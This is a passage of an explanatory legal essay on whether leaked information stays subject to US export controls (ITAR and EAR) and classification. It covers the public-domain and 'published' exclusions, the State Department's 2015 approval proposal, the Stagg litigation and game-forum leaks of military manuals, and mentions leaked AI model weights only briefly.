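# Whether leaked information stays under export control and classification, and what follows for leaked AI model weights

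## What the law controls, and the questions a leak raises

Export control laws let a government decide what may leave its territory and who abroad may have it. They cover goods such as missiles and machine tools, as well as information such as drawings, formulas, software and instructions for making a part. Secrecy law overlaps with export control and restricts who may see certain government information, whether at home or abroad. Most export rules do not cover information that is already public, but this exclusion is harder to apply when the information became public through a leak, meaning that someone released it without the consent of its holder or without a government approval that the law requires. This problem has long existed for weapons drawings. It now also arises for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run and modify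 the model.

Governments control information because recipients can use it to make the controlled goods themselves. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) describe "build-to-print" transactions, in which a foreign firm has the factory and the skill to make a military part and needs only the drawings. With them, it can make the part without help from the American exporter, so blocking shipments of the part would achieve little if the drawings could still be emailed. Drawings are not always enough, though. The same regulations treat "manufacturing know-how", the detailed processes and techniques needed to turn a design into a finished, qualified article, as separate, and a build-to-print deal does not include it.

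### Three systems

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the regulations under the Arms Export Control Act. Controlled information about these items is called "technical data". Broadly, it is what someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item, whether in the form of a blueprint, a photograph or written instructions. It does not include general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, or basic marketing descriptions. An American who wants to disclose technical data to a foreigner needs a licence unless an exemption applies. *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), applies the same rule to disclosures made in person,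 by telephone, by letter or electronically.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most of the rest: civilian goods, "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, and many military items that used to fall under the ITAR. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* starts with everything located in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, then subtracts a list of exclusions. What remains is "subject to the EAR", and the regulations impose no obligations on anything else. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will get it and for what use. Sensitive items have a code on the Commerce Control List, called the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The EAR's term for controlled information is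 "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The ITAR are stricter than the EAR. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) described the aim as "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items".

Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify government information as confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage its disclosure could do to national security. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it, so Americans without a clearance are excluded, as foreigners are. Export control mostly leaves Americans free to share things with one another inside the country, but restricts sharing with foreign persons. The two systems overlap because classified information about military items is technical data under the ITAR, and anyone exporting it must meet the requirements of both the State Department and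 the Defense Department's security manual. But export control does not depend on classification. When a commenter claimed that the government could restrict research it had funded only by classifying it, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that this was incorrect.

(Other agencies have smaller territories. As Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* sets out, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, while the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear exports.)

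### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is much broader than shipping goods. Sending a file from the United States to another country is an export, and a State Department rule in the Federal Register (2016) confirmed that this applies to technical data in physical, electronic, verbal or any other format. Taking data abroad also counts, so an engineer who flies to a foreign trade fair with controlled drawings on her laptop has exported them, though an exemption may cover her if she keeps them secure. The one large exception is that, under both sets of regulations, sending unclassified data with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that no third party gets the means to decrypt it and the sender keeps it away from certain countries. Giving a foreigner the password to the encrypted data can then require the same permission as giving them the data itself.

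An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a visiting foreign engineer, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a "deemed export". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, that country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected individuals do not count as foreign persons. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions and firms in the biochemical, medical and computer sectors among the typical users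 of deemed export licences.

A "release" triggers a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, this happens mainly when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology, or when someone exchanges technology with a foreign person in speech or writing. A visitor who glances at a turbine on the shop floor may well learn nothing about how to build one, and an inspection that reveals no technology is not a release. The Commerce and State Departments agreed in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access is not a release either. However, the State Department's rule in the Federal Register adds that once a foreign person does open the data, whoever provided the access is the exporter.

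Posting a file online does not fit neatly into these ideas, because nobody sends the file to a foreigner but any foreigner with an internet connection can download it. University compliance offices treat posting as a way of exporting, and the University of Pittsburgh lists it with email, fax and telephone discussions. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) would have added internet posting to the ITAR's definition of export. A year later, the Department deferred that paragraph to a separate rulemaking and kept its existing controls in place. The 2022 text of the definition still does not mention the internet, so exporters have to work from the general wording about transmission and release.

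### Why public information falls outside

Both sets of export rules exclude information that is open to everyone, such as library books, issued patents and talks at open conferences. One reason is that a licence requirement cannot keep a fact from foreign readers who can find it in a library, and it would burden everyone at home who teaches or writes about the subject. Another is a policy of protecting open science. A presidential directive of 1985 defined "fundamental research" as, roughly, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and agencies have since built that definition into many rules. The exclusion also exists outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the exclusion's wording is substantially the same as that used by four multilateral groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their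 controls on arms and dual-use goods.

Research must actually be open to qualify for the exclusion from export control. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a confidentiality agreement about research, or letting a sponsor dictate which results they may publish, brings the research under export control. For some kinds of release to count as public, the ITAR require approval from a government office, while the EAR require that the public can get the material without restrictions on passing it on. Classification has no comparable exclusion, and information stays classified until the government declassifies it.

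### How information gets out

In the familiar case, an insider posts the material. In 2023 the FBI accused Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, of sharing classified documents on three online servers. The servers had more than 150 members, according to *Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says* (Perez, 2023). Teixeira pleaded guilty the next year. A closed chat group of that size is not obviously "the public", so this kind of leak may become a publication only later, when someone else releases the material more widely. Sometimes the leaker and the publisher are different people from the start. *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (Department of Justice, 2026) describes a contractor who allegedly passed information to another person, who repeatedly posted classified material to an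 online publication.

Outsiders also steal information. On 25 November 2026 the Canadian government discovered a breach of its online system for military export permits. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Canada’s Military Export Portal Breach Affects About 125,000 Files* that the government had contacted about 4,600 people and organisations. According to InternetUA's *Виток військових даних. Хакери зламали одну з систем уряду Канади* (2026), almost 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permits filed through the system in 2025 concerned munitions. Exporters had submitted their papers to the system because the law required a permit, so it is hard to see them as at fault.

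Information can also leak by mistake, as when an employee uploads the wrong folder to a public website. During the 2016 revision of the ITAR, several commenters objected that the definition of export was so broad that people could break the rules by accident, by sharing material they did not think was technical data. The Department of State declined to narrow the definition of export, answering that the definition of technical data already sets the limits.

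A licensee's breach is different again because it starts with a lawful transfer. The State Department may license a foreign manufacturer to receive technical data, but the regulations in the eCFR forbid the manufacturer to send the data to another country, or to disclose it to a national of another country, without further written approval. If the manufacturer posts the data anyway, the posting is a violation, but the original export remains lawful.

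Intruders do not always publish what they take. A foreign intelligence service that copies a database has good reason to keep the theft secret. Strictly speaking, this is not a leak, because the public has no access to what was copied, and nobody can argue that the information has become public. The theft may still do more harm than a public posting that no adversary reads.

### Four questions

Someone who shrugs that a leaked file is "already on the internet" may have any of four questions in mind:

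1. Does the law still control the information?
2. Who is liable for the leak?
3. May others pass the information on?
4. Must the original holder keep guarding its own copies?

A leak raises several questions that people often treat as one. Whether information is controlled depends on the information's status. If a drawing is no longer subject to the EAR, nobody has a duty under the EAR in handling it, whether they are the leaker's colleagues or strangers on another continent.

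Liability depends on what a particular person did. Someone could conceivably break the law by releasing a document, and that same release could end control over the document. Whoever held the information is not necessarily liable. When a database is hacked, the Bureau of Industry and Security holds the hacker responsible rather than the unwitting victim, because the hacker caused the release. The victim becomes liable only by doing something more, such as conspiring with the hacker or storing the technology knowing that the hacker would take it. Not knowing that the files held controlled technology is no defense for the hacker. The State Department applies a looser standard, weighing the relative culpability of all the parties.

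Newspapers, mirror sites and lecturers are not free to pass on leaked material merely because they had no part in the leak and signed no agreement with the holder. Under the eCFR, the controls on exporting technical data apply whether or not the exporter makes military items, so a blogger can in principle be an exporter. The constitutional protection of speech weighs against applying these controls, and it may matter more for a publisher than for an employee who promised to keep a secret.

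The holder still has the file, and perhaps fuller versions and related papers. Export rules impose some duties of care directly. An American who carries technical data abroad under the ITAR's exemption for travelling employees must take sufficient precautions against its unauthorized release. The regulation gives encryption, secure network connections, passwords and firewalls as examples. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* notes that even information counted as public for export purposes can still be subject to a contract, a sponsor's terms, a confidentiality duty or classification. A firm could therefore owe its customer secure storage for a document that is free of export control.

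### A jet-engine part, Monday to Thursday

A hypothetical example helps separate the questions. An American company makes a jet engine part using a process sheet that lists the steps, temperatures and times. The sheet is unclassified but export-controlled. On Monday an employee posts it on a public forum without the company's consent and without asking any government office. On Tuesday other users copy it to mirror sites. On Wednesday a newspaper prints it. On Thursday an engineer in another country downloads it. The company still has the original on its server.

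The sheet is valuable because it holds know-how that drawings leave out. It could fall under either department. If the part belongs to a military engine on the Munitions List, the sheet is technical data under the ITAR. If the engine is civilian, the EAR apply, and they are strict in this field. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows no minimum threshold for certain US technology under ECCN 9E003, the entry for gas-turbine engines, so if someone abroad redraws that technology or mixes it into other work, the result remains subject to the EAR however small the US share.

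The people involved differ in what they knew and what they had promised. The employee owed the company a duty and knew where the file came from. Those who ran the mirrors may have known only what the forum post said, while the newspaper presumably had time to get advice. The engineer who opened the sheet on Thursday is the first foreign person known to have done so, which matters if an export requires an actual foreign reader. On Friday morning, the company's compliance officer has to decide whether to keep the original behind its password and whether she may email a copy to a supplier in Germany, who correctly points out that he could get it from the newspaper.

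## The view that a leak changes nothing without government approval

According to the State Department's 2015 description of its rules, information about military items becomes legally public only if a competent government office has approved its release. This is the authorization requirement. Where it applies, the process sheet that the employee posted is still technical data, however many people have read it, and nobody may export it without a licence or an exemption.

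A sensible reason to require government approval is that, without it, a worse violation could leave less to regulate. Posting technical data on an open website is about as complete an export as anyone could make. If posting also took the data out of the ITAR, an engineer could end control of a drawing by putting it online, even though emailing it to one foreign buyer without a licence would leave it controlled.

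The harm from a leak may also grow each time someone republishes the material. Government lawyers argued this before a federal appeals court in 2016, using the example of information from an obscure journal that someone later posts online. A foreign weapons engineer could have found the journal, but probably didn't. If legal controls ended when information first became public, they could not be used to stop republication, even in cases where it would cause most of the harm.

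The Defense Department worked from a similar premise in *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data and Technology From Public Disclosure* (2016), a rule it proposed that October, which equated disclosing technical data to the public with "providing uncontrolled foreign access" to it. The proposal covered the Department's own staff, contractors and grantees. A company that wanted the Department's export-controlled data had to name a custodian for it and explain why it needed the data, and about 24,000 US companies held such certifications. Technical data could stay restricted even after it was declassified. But the proposal added no controls on private firms and individuals beyond those in export law and their own agreements, and it did not cover anything already in the public domain as the ITAR defines it. The rule would therefore have bound people who had accepted obligations to the Department,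 and it offers little help with a stranger who finds the data online.

### Eight channels into the public domain

Whether the ITAR already contain an authorization requirement depends on their definition of "public domain". The definition is now in section 120.34, but older documents cite it as section 120.11, its number before the State Department reorganised the definitions in the Federal Register in March 2022. Information in the public domain is not technical data, so the licensing rules do not apply to it. To qualify, information must be published and generally accessible or available to the public through one of eight channels listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022).

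| Channel | Is government approval a condition? | Could leaked data arrive this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at newsstands and bookstores | No | Yes, if a newspaper or book prints it |
| Subscriptions open to anyone who wants one | No | Yes, through a newspaper or trade magazine |
| Second-class mailing privileges, a postal rate for periodicals | No | Yes, in the same way |
| Libraries open to the public, or from which the public can get documents | No | Yes, once a library holds a copy |
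| Patents available at any patent office | No | Rarely, since somebody would have to patent it |
| Unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show in the United States that is generally accessible to the public | No | Yes, if a speaker hands it out |
| Public release in any form | Yes, from the "cognizant" department or agency | Only if an agency approves |
| Fundamental research at accredited US universities | No, though restrictions on publication can disqualify it | Hardly ever, since companies do not ordinarily publish such data |

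Government approval is a condition of only one channel into the public domain, public release. A magazine article qualifies if people can buy the magazine at a newsstand, whether or not anyone at the Pentagon cleared the article. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2004) has the same wording for the newsstand, subscription and library channels, so this is not a recent relaxation.

The list does not mention the internet. Only the public release channel covers distribution "in any form", and it is also the only channel that requires approval. On this reading, a file on a public forum is in the public domain only if an agency approved its release or if people can get the same information through another listed channel, such as a bookstore. This is the Department's strongest argument from the existing text, and it means the Department hardly needs a new authorization requirement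 for a leak that has appeared only on the internet.

Courts examined the list after Stagg P.C., a New York law firm specialising in export controls, sued the Department in 2015. In 2019 the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, treated the eight channels as a closed list rather than a set of examples. She accepted that a library can exist online, but not that the whole internet is one. She also held that uploading technical data to the public internet is an export. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, left the internet question open because the firm's complaint had mentioned only material from bookstores and libraries.

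The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* reads the list more broadly, counting websites with no access controls among the sources of public-domain information. The regulation offers little clear support for this reading, and someone who relied on it to repost a leaked drawing could be handling what the State Department regards as technical data.

The Department can also point to the structure of the regulations. The public-release channel refers to a separate licensing exemption for technical data that the government has approved for release. If anyone could remove technical data from control by publishing it, few people would ask for that approval. This argument isn't conclusive, because the exemption would still help a firm that wants to send approved data abroad before anyone has published it. But the cross-reference does suggest that the drafters expected publishers to seek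 approval at least some of the time.

### The proposal of June 2015

In its 2015 proposal, the Department of State described the list of channels as too limited and inflexible for the range of media people now use. It wanted to replace the list with a general test, close to the Commerce Department's, under which information would be in the public domain once someone had made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The proposal would have kept libraries and trade shows as examples and added public websites and manuscripts that an author had sent to a journal's editors or reviewers intending to publish them.

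Then came an exception. Under a new paragraph, 120.11(b), technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made it public without authorization from one of four sources:

1. the State Department's own Directorate of Defense Trade Controls;
2. the Defense Department's Office of Security Review;
3. the government contracting body for the work, if it had the authority to allow publication;
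4. another US government official with that authority.

Even a company that had developed a military part entirely with its own money would have needed one of the four approvals before publishing the process for making it. Fundamental research, general principles taught in schools and the contents of published patents did not need approval, because the Department did not count them as technical data. Anyone unsure about a document could ask the Department for a ruling on whether the ITAR covered it.

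The Department also said that technical data published without authorization "remains subject to the ITAR". A new provision, section 127.1(a)(6), would have made it an offence for anyone, American or foreign, to export such data or make it public again if they knew that the original release was unauthorized. Passing the data on without that knowledge would not have been a violation. But the Department considered it a violation to post technical data without authorization in the first place, even if the poster had no specific knowledge that a foreigner would read it.

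Knowledge is usually hard to prove, but the Department could create it by telling a person that the original release was unauthorized and that further dissemination would violate the ITAR. Under the proposal, a mirror-site operator who copied the jet-engine sheet without knowing this would have done nothing wrong. If he then received a letter from the Department informing him and left the file up, he would probably be committing an offence from then on.

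Under this arrangement, the sheet remains technical data, but a stranger's obligations begin only when he learns where it came from. The phrase "a leak changes nothing" leaves out this distinction. In practice, though, a letter stops only its recipient, who can infer from it that the document is probably genuine. If the Department published its warning to reach everyone, it would confirm the same thing to foreign intelligence services.

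### Whether the requirement was new

The Department of State insisted that the approval requirement was "not new", only a more explicit statement of existing law, under which people already had to obtain a licence or other authorization before releasing technical data. There is much truth in this. An engineer who reads out a controlled process to an audience that includes foreigners is exporting it, and the ITAR have long required permission for that.

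But the proposed paragraph also covered the status of data after someone had released it without permission. An engineer can break the law by publishing a process in a magazine, and the process can still be in the public domain once the magazine is on sale. The Department's explanation supported a duty to ask before publishing, but it did not show that the existing rules still controlled data published without asking.

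The history does not help the Department much either. Until 1984, a footnote in the ITAR made the person who wanted to publish responsible for getting government approval. The Department removed it that year, after lawyers at the Justice Department had raised constitutional doubts. Stagg P.C. (2017) relied on this removal when it asked the Supreme Court to take its case. The Court declined to hear the case, without ruling on whether the argument was right.

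In 1996 the Department took a position that is hard to reconcile with "not new". Daniel Bernstein, who had written encryption software when encryption was on the Munitions List, was suing over the export rules. An official had told him by telephone that putting technical data in a public library without approval could be an export violation. Bernstein argued that this made the public-domain exclusion worthless, since nothing could enter the public domain until the government allowed it. The Department's lawyers told the court that this was "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation of the provision", according to Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015). They were defending the rules against a constitutional challenge and had reason to make them sound mild, but the reading they rejected was very nearly the one the Department described as settled law in 2015.

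Some publishers did ask for permission. One was Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for making guns. In *Defense Distributed et al v United States Department of State et al* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the company said that in September 2014 it had requested prepublication approval of files for a machine that can make gun parts. It resubmitted the request and received an answer in April 2015. The Department decided that the ITAR did not cover the machine or the software needed to build and run it, but did cover files for producing defense articles, such as partly finished rifle receivers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a civil-liberties group, told an appeals court in the same dispute that the government had imposed "a Prepublication Review Regime" on technical information with military uses. The EFF meant this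 as a complaint, but its description supports the Department's point that the practice existed before the proposal.

In the *Stagg* litigation, the firm wanted to use examples of technical data at public conferences and on its website. It said it had found the material in bookstores and libraries and that the government had never authorized its release. At a hearing in 2016, the government confirmed that the firm had described its interpretation correctly. Four years later the Second Circuit rejected it. The court found that the ITAR do not state or imply that information needs prior government authorization to be in the public domain, as long as it is published and available through a listed channel. It held that the regulations were unambiguous, so it owed the Department no deference, and that the 2015 notice to the contrary "has no effect".

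The court dismissed the lawsuit anyway because it found that Stagg no longer faced any threat from the rules it was challenging. This makes the decision a slightly odd precedent, though the judges added that their finding about the firm's activities would bind the parties in a later case. The Department had already softened its position somewhat by then. Courthouse News reported that the Department now said on its website that people could republish information from library books, printed newspapers sold at newsstands and similar sources without approval.

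The claim fails for information that has reached a newsstand, a bookstore or a library. It is much stronger for information that is only on the internet, because the public-release channel already required approval. The proposal would have added websites as a route into the public domain, but required approval for every medium.

### What a reader could know

The critics' main complaint was that the approval requirement was impractical. On Export Law Blog, the export lawyer Clif Burns gave the example of someone who finds a picture of a fighter jet online. That person could repost it only if one of four kinds of official had authorized the original posting, and would have no way to find out. Burns doubted that anyone could even say which officials belonged in the last two categories. Documents that the Defense Department has cleared often carry a printed notice of the clearance, which helps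 a little, but pages that a private company wrote for its own use usually have no such notice.

The Department had already addressed this in its proposal, under which someone who did not know about the missing approval would not be liable. That would protect a casual reader who shares a picture. Burns was unsure how far the protection went, because the word "know" in regulations sometimes covers people who failed to make reasonable inquiries. If it did so here, the reader would again have to trace approvals.

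Even if knowledge meant actual knowledge, the rule would burden careful people most. A blogger who reposts the jet-engine sheet without checking it would be safe, but a trade journalist who calls the manufacturer to check that the sheet is genuine may learn that an employee leaked it, and then she could not publish it without permission. The compliance officer would be in the worst position, because she knows exactly how the sheet got out and so could never use its publication as a reason to share it.

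Companies also worried about information they had already posted. A defense firm might have taken material for its website from sources it assumed were public. Burns pointed out that the proposal had no time limit, so the firm would have had to consider everything it had ever posted. In a client alert, *State and Commerce Publish Much Anticipated Proposed Rules* (2015), the law firm Wiley Rein reported private-sector complaints about the approval requirement within weeks of its publication. Universities had less to fear because the Department left fundamental research outside the scheme.

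These objections make a strong case that the rule is unfair to readers, but they don't address the argument that publication should not cure an illegal export. A narrower rule might have met both concerns, for example by applying only to people who had received an official notice, or only for a limited period after a leak. The Department did not propose either limit.

### What became of the proposal

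The following June, the Department of State (2016) issued an interim rule that adopted new definitions of "export" and "release." It deferred the public-domain definition and the clause on internet posting to separate rulemakings, where it promised to answer the public's comments.

The Department has since returned to other parts of the 2015 package, but not to the authorization requirement. It adopted the rule on encrypted data, and in 2025 it clarified that data in transit over the internet is not stored in the countries it passes through, according to DLA Piper (2025). The 2022 reorganisation renumbered the definition and kept the eight channels. The approval requirement would have gone in the paragraph after the list of channels, which contains only the word "Reserved" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 120* as it stood in September 2026.

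The Department also did not adopt the part of the proposal that expressly protected people who pass on leaked data without knowing its origin, so the proposal's failure did not simply favour publishers. Criminal punishment under the ITAR requires a willful violation. The provision on civil penalties does not mention the violator's state of mind, and the Second Circuit declined to say whether it requires a particular one. Someone who innocently reposts technical data from a forum therefore has to rely on the Department's restraint or on a constitutional defense, instead of the clear rule the proposal would have provided.

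### Military manuals on a game forum

Leaks of this kind can happen for trivial reasons. *War Thunder*, published by Gaijin Entertainment, is an online combat game with detailed models of real tanks and aircraft. Players argue on its forum about how accurate these models are, and several have posted military documents to prove a point. In July 2021 a user who said he was a British tank commander posted edited pages from the Challenger 2 tank's manual. That October another user posted material from the manual for the French Leclerc tank. In January 2023 players posted material on two American fighters, the F-16 and the F-15E.

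Gaijin's moderators deleted the posts, and the company has repeatedly said that it does not use such documents to design its vehicles. In the Challenger case, a moderator also told the poster that the British Ministry of Defence had confirmed in writing that the document was still classified, and warned that continuing to spread it would violate the Official Secrets Act. The State Department wanted to be able to give a very similar notice. After reading the moderator's warning, nobody in the discussion could plausibly say they thought the pages were free to share.

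The ITAR, which the State Department administers, can apply to a British tank because the term "defense article" covers foreign equipment that fits a description on the Munitions List. Information also counts as classified under the ITAR if another government has classified it under its own rules. An American who sent the Challenger pages to a friend abroad could therefore have been exporting technical data, and might also have broken British law.

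Whether the American manuals were still technical data depends largely on where else people could get them. Posting pages on a game forum does not make them public the way selling them at a newsstand or putting them in a library would. If no agency had approved their release and no other channel carried them, they were still technical data, and Gaijin was right to treat them that way even though anyone could have saved a copy. Manuals for older aircraft do circulate among collectors, so a player might honestly believe that a document is public. That belief would be supported if a bookstore sold the same manual to anyone, but probably not if one collector sold it privately to another.

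### The engine sheet under the ITAR

Suppose the jet-engine part belongs to a military engine, and on Monday the employee posts the sheet without a licence. Judge Failla would call the upload itself an export. Even if an export requires a foreign reader, that requirement is met on Thursday, when the engineer abroad opens the file.

The posting does not put the sheet in the public domain, because the forum is not one of the listed channels and no agency has approved the release. The number of mirror sites on Tuesday does not change this. So far, the Department's 2015 view and the existing text lead to the same result.

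The two views give different results on Wednesday, when the newspaper prints the sheet. Under the 2015 view, the printing makes no difference, because there is still no approval. Under the text as the Second Circuit read it, whatever the newspaper printed is now in the public domain and is no longer technical data, because the newspaper is sold at newsstands, people can subscribe to it, and libraries will keep copies. The definition has no exception for information that reached the newsstand illegally. The newspaper may have made an unlicensed export of its own by printing the sheet, and whether the government could punish it for that is largely a First Amendment question.

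The Second Circuit's decision leaves some room for doubt. It concerned a law firm's teaching materials, and a court might try harder to avoid applying the text as written if a leaker had exposed a company's military process. The first trial judge in *Stagg* refused an injunction partly because she had to assume the worst case, in which the firm would repackage data on highly sensitive weapons from an unauthorized source. Courts outside the Second Circuit's three states are free to disagree with its decision.

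The compliance officer's options depend on exactly what the newspaper printed. If it printed the whole sheet, the information in the company's copy has the same status as the newspaper's, and on the better reading of the ITAR she may send it to the supplier in Germany. If the editors blacked out the temperatures, the temperatures are still technical data. So are a later revision of the sheet, an engineer's notes in the margin and the related files on the same server. The Second Circuit similarly said that public-domain material comes back under control if its technical content is changed, but not if only its typeface or layout is. She would be prudent to send the supplier the newspaper page rather than the company's copy, and to ask the Department for a licence if he needs anything more.

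Oddly, the sheet stays under control if it is posted on a forum that anyone can read, but not if it is printed in a newspaper with a few thousand readers. The 2015 proposal would have removed this difference by requiring approval in every medium. The difference would also disappear if the only test were whether the public can get the information. The EAR, which would govern the sheet if the engine were civilian, is closer to that test.

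## The view that information open to everyone is no longer controlled

If the engine is civilian, the process sheet may have stopped being export-controlled on Monday, when the employee posted it on a public forum. The EAR do not cover "published" technology or software, and whether something is published depends on what the public can get, regardless of who approved the release. Under the current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

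This test is easy to apply. An exporter can check whether a document is published by trying to download it or borrow it from a library. She does not have to find out who first released it and who gave permission, which critics of the State Department's 2015 approval rule considered impossible.

The test also follows from one of the reasons for excluding public information, which is that a licence requirement cannot keep it from foreign readers. In guidance from September 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason for leaving patented information uncontrolled. A leaked sheet on a dozen mirror sites is in much the same position. If the EAR still covered it, American companies would need licences to discuss it with some foreign partners while their foreign competitors read it freely. The reasoning is weaker in the first hours after a leak, when few people have copies and a quick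 removal might still work, but the definition does not require any time to pass.

### What counts as published

BIS calls information unclassified if the government has not classified it under Executive Order 13526 or a comparable earlier or later order. A company's own "confidential" stamp does not affect this. The requirement that information be unclassified is the only part of the EAR's definition of "published" that depends on a government decision, and it means that posting a classified process does not make it "published" under the EAR.

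Someone must also have made the information available to the public. The EAR lists subscriptions open to anyone, libraries, open conferences, public websites and manuscripts submitted for publication. In its 2015 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security described these as representative examples, so a new medium can qualify without a change to the regulation. The trial judge in *Stagg*, by contrast, treated the ITAR's eight channels as a closed list.

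The Bureau of Industry and Security has given examples of how open the access must be. A doctoral thesis that is not readily available in the university's library is not published. A conference can still be open if the organisers choose among applicants on technical merit and anyone qualified may apply. Technology that visitors learn about on a factory tour may be published if the tour is open to everyone, including the company's competitors. By these standards, the online servers on which Jack Teixeira shared documents were probably not public, and a hackers' forum that admits members by invitation is probably not public either. A file that a company has left on an unprotected server at an unadvertised address is a harder case. Anyone could open it, but it is doubtful that the company has distributed it to the public.

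Finally, recipients must be free to pass the information on. If conference organisers forbid people to take notes or keep any other record, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not consider the conference open, whatever its size. A licence that forbids redistribution, such as Meta's 2023 terms for its LLaMA model, is plausibly a restriction of the same kind. A high price used to matter too. Until 2016, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) included BIS guidance that technical handbooks costing about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 were subject to the EAR, because the price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The present definition sets no price limit.

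None of these conditions depends on who released the information or whether they had the right to. The phrase "has been made available" covers release by an author, a careless employee or a thief. One of the regulation's examples does depend on purpose, since a manuscript counts as published when its author submits it with the intention of making it public. But that example extends the definition to material that is not yet public, without narrowing it for material that already is.

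### How BIS answered questions about leaks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed most of this wording on 3 June 2015, the same day that the State Department proposed its approval requirement. The two agencies had drafted their rules in parallel, and BIS wrote that if different concerns justified different controls, the differences should be clear. BIS received thirty comments opposing the approval requirement and replied that they concerned the ITAR, since its own definition had no corresponding provision.

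The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) summarised letters from other commenters on the Commerce definition. One observed that releasing controlled technology would apparently end control over it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the definition did not specify how long the posting had to last. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS added no safeguard in response and confirmed that technology published as the definition provides is not subject to the EAR.

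One commenter came close to asking about theft, remarking that the definition did not appear to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed, and added that other laws and regulations address such cases. BIS may have meant that the definition applies no matter who posts the information, and that owners should seek a remedy elsewhere, presumably in trade secret or computer crime law. Or it may have meant that the definition leaves the status of stolen information unsettled. The first interpretation fits better with the general wording and with the confirmation that BIS had just given. If BIS had thought that stolen technology stayed under control, this reply was the obvious place to say so. But BIS agreed only that the definition does not address such postings, and did not rule that information counts as published when a thief posts it.

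### Whether the owner's restrictions survive a theft

The engine company could argue that its restrictions still apply to the sheet on the forum, even though the public now has it. The company kept the sheet behind a password, and the employee had promised to keep it secret. On this view, he had no power to lift those restrictions, just as a car thief cannot make a buyer the car's owner.

The best official support for the company's position is in older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS said that the EAR did not cover information on an electronic bulletin board, a forerunner of the web forum, but it assumed that "the owner or originator" had uploaded the information. When BIS removed this guidance from the regulations in 2016, it promised to put all the content on its website. The guidance it issued that September has no version of the bulletin-board answer.

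The assumption that the uploader owns the information may matter less than it seems to. The old test depended partly on price, and BIS reasoned that the information was publicly available because the person who provided it received nothing for its inherent value. It was natural to describe that person as the owner, but a thief who posts files for free also charges nothing. The main reason for the assumption disappeared when the price test was removed.

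Copyright is a bigger problem for the company. A copyright holder can limit a book's spread by stopping others from reproducing it. Yet BIS explained in 2015 and 2016 that neither copyright nor ordinary property rights in the paper or disk are relevant restrictions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists contain a note to the same effect on copyright. "Restrictions" therefore cannot mean every legal right that an owner keeps after a document becomes public.

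The company can fairly reply that excluding copyright leaves open whether secrecy obligations count. Copyright protects the wording and layout of a manual, so a reader may still explain the process in her own words, whereas a duty of confidence covers the process itself. But secrecy obligations do not restrict the public at large. They mainly bind people who promised secrecy or who know that someone obtained the information wrongfully, and American trade-secret law usually stops protecting information once it is generally known.

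The State Department's 2015 proposal also counts against the company. It combined the same general test with a separate paragraph that kept data controlled after an unauthorized release. If a leaker's lack of authority were already enough to keep data controlled, most of that paragraph would have been unnecessary. The Department evidently thought that, without the paragraph, leaked data would no longer be controlled under the general test.

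According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a scientist who accepted government money and agreed to limits on releasing her results may still send papers abroad for an open conference, even if releasing them violates that agreement. She may face penalties under other laws, but breaking the agreement does not itself violate the EAR.

In the same guidance, however, BIS treats government-funded results as subject to the EAR if someone communicates them in violation of a required security review. That answer concerns the exclusion for fundamental research, which depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. A scientist who breaks her agreement and shares results privately loses that exclusion, but if the results become public, she can apparently still rely on the exclusion for published information. BIS could have made such a breach disqualifying under both exclusions, but it did so only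 for fundamental research.

The company's argument would probably fail for a document that anyone can download. It would be stronger if the website required each reader to agree not to share the document. Oddly, a thief who required this agreement might keep the document under control more reliably than its owner could.

### Whether the posting itself is illegal

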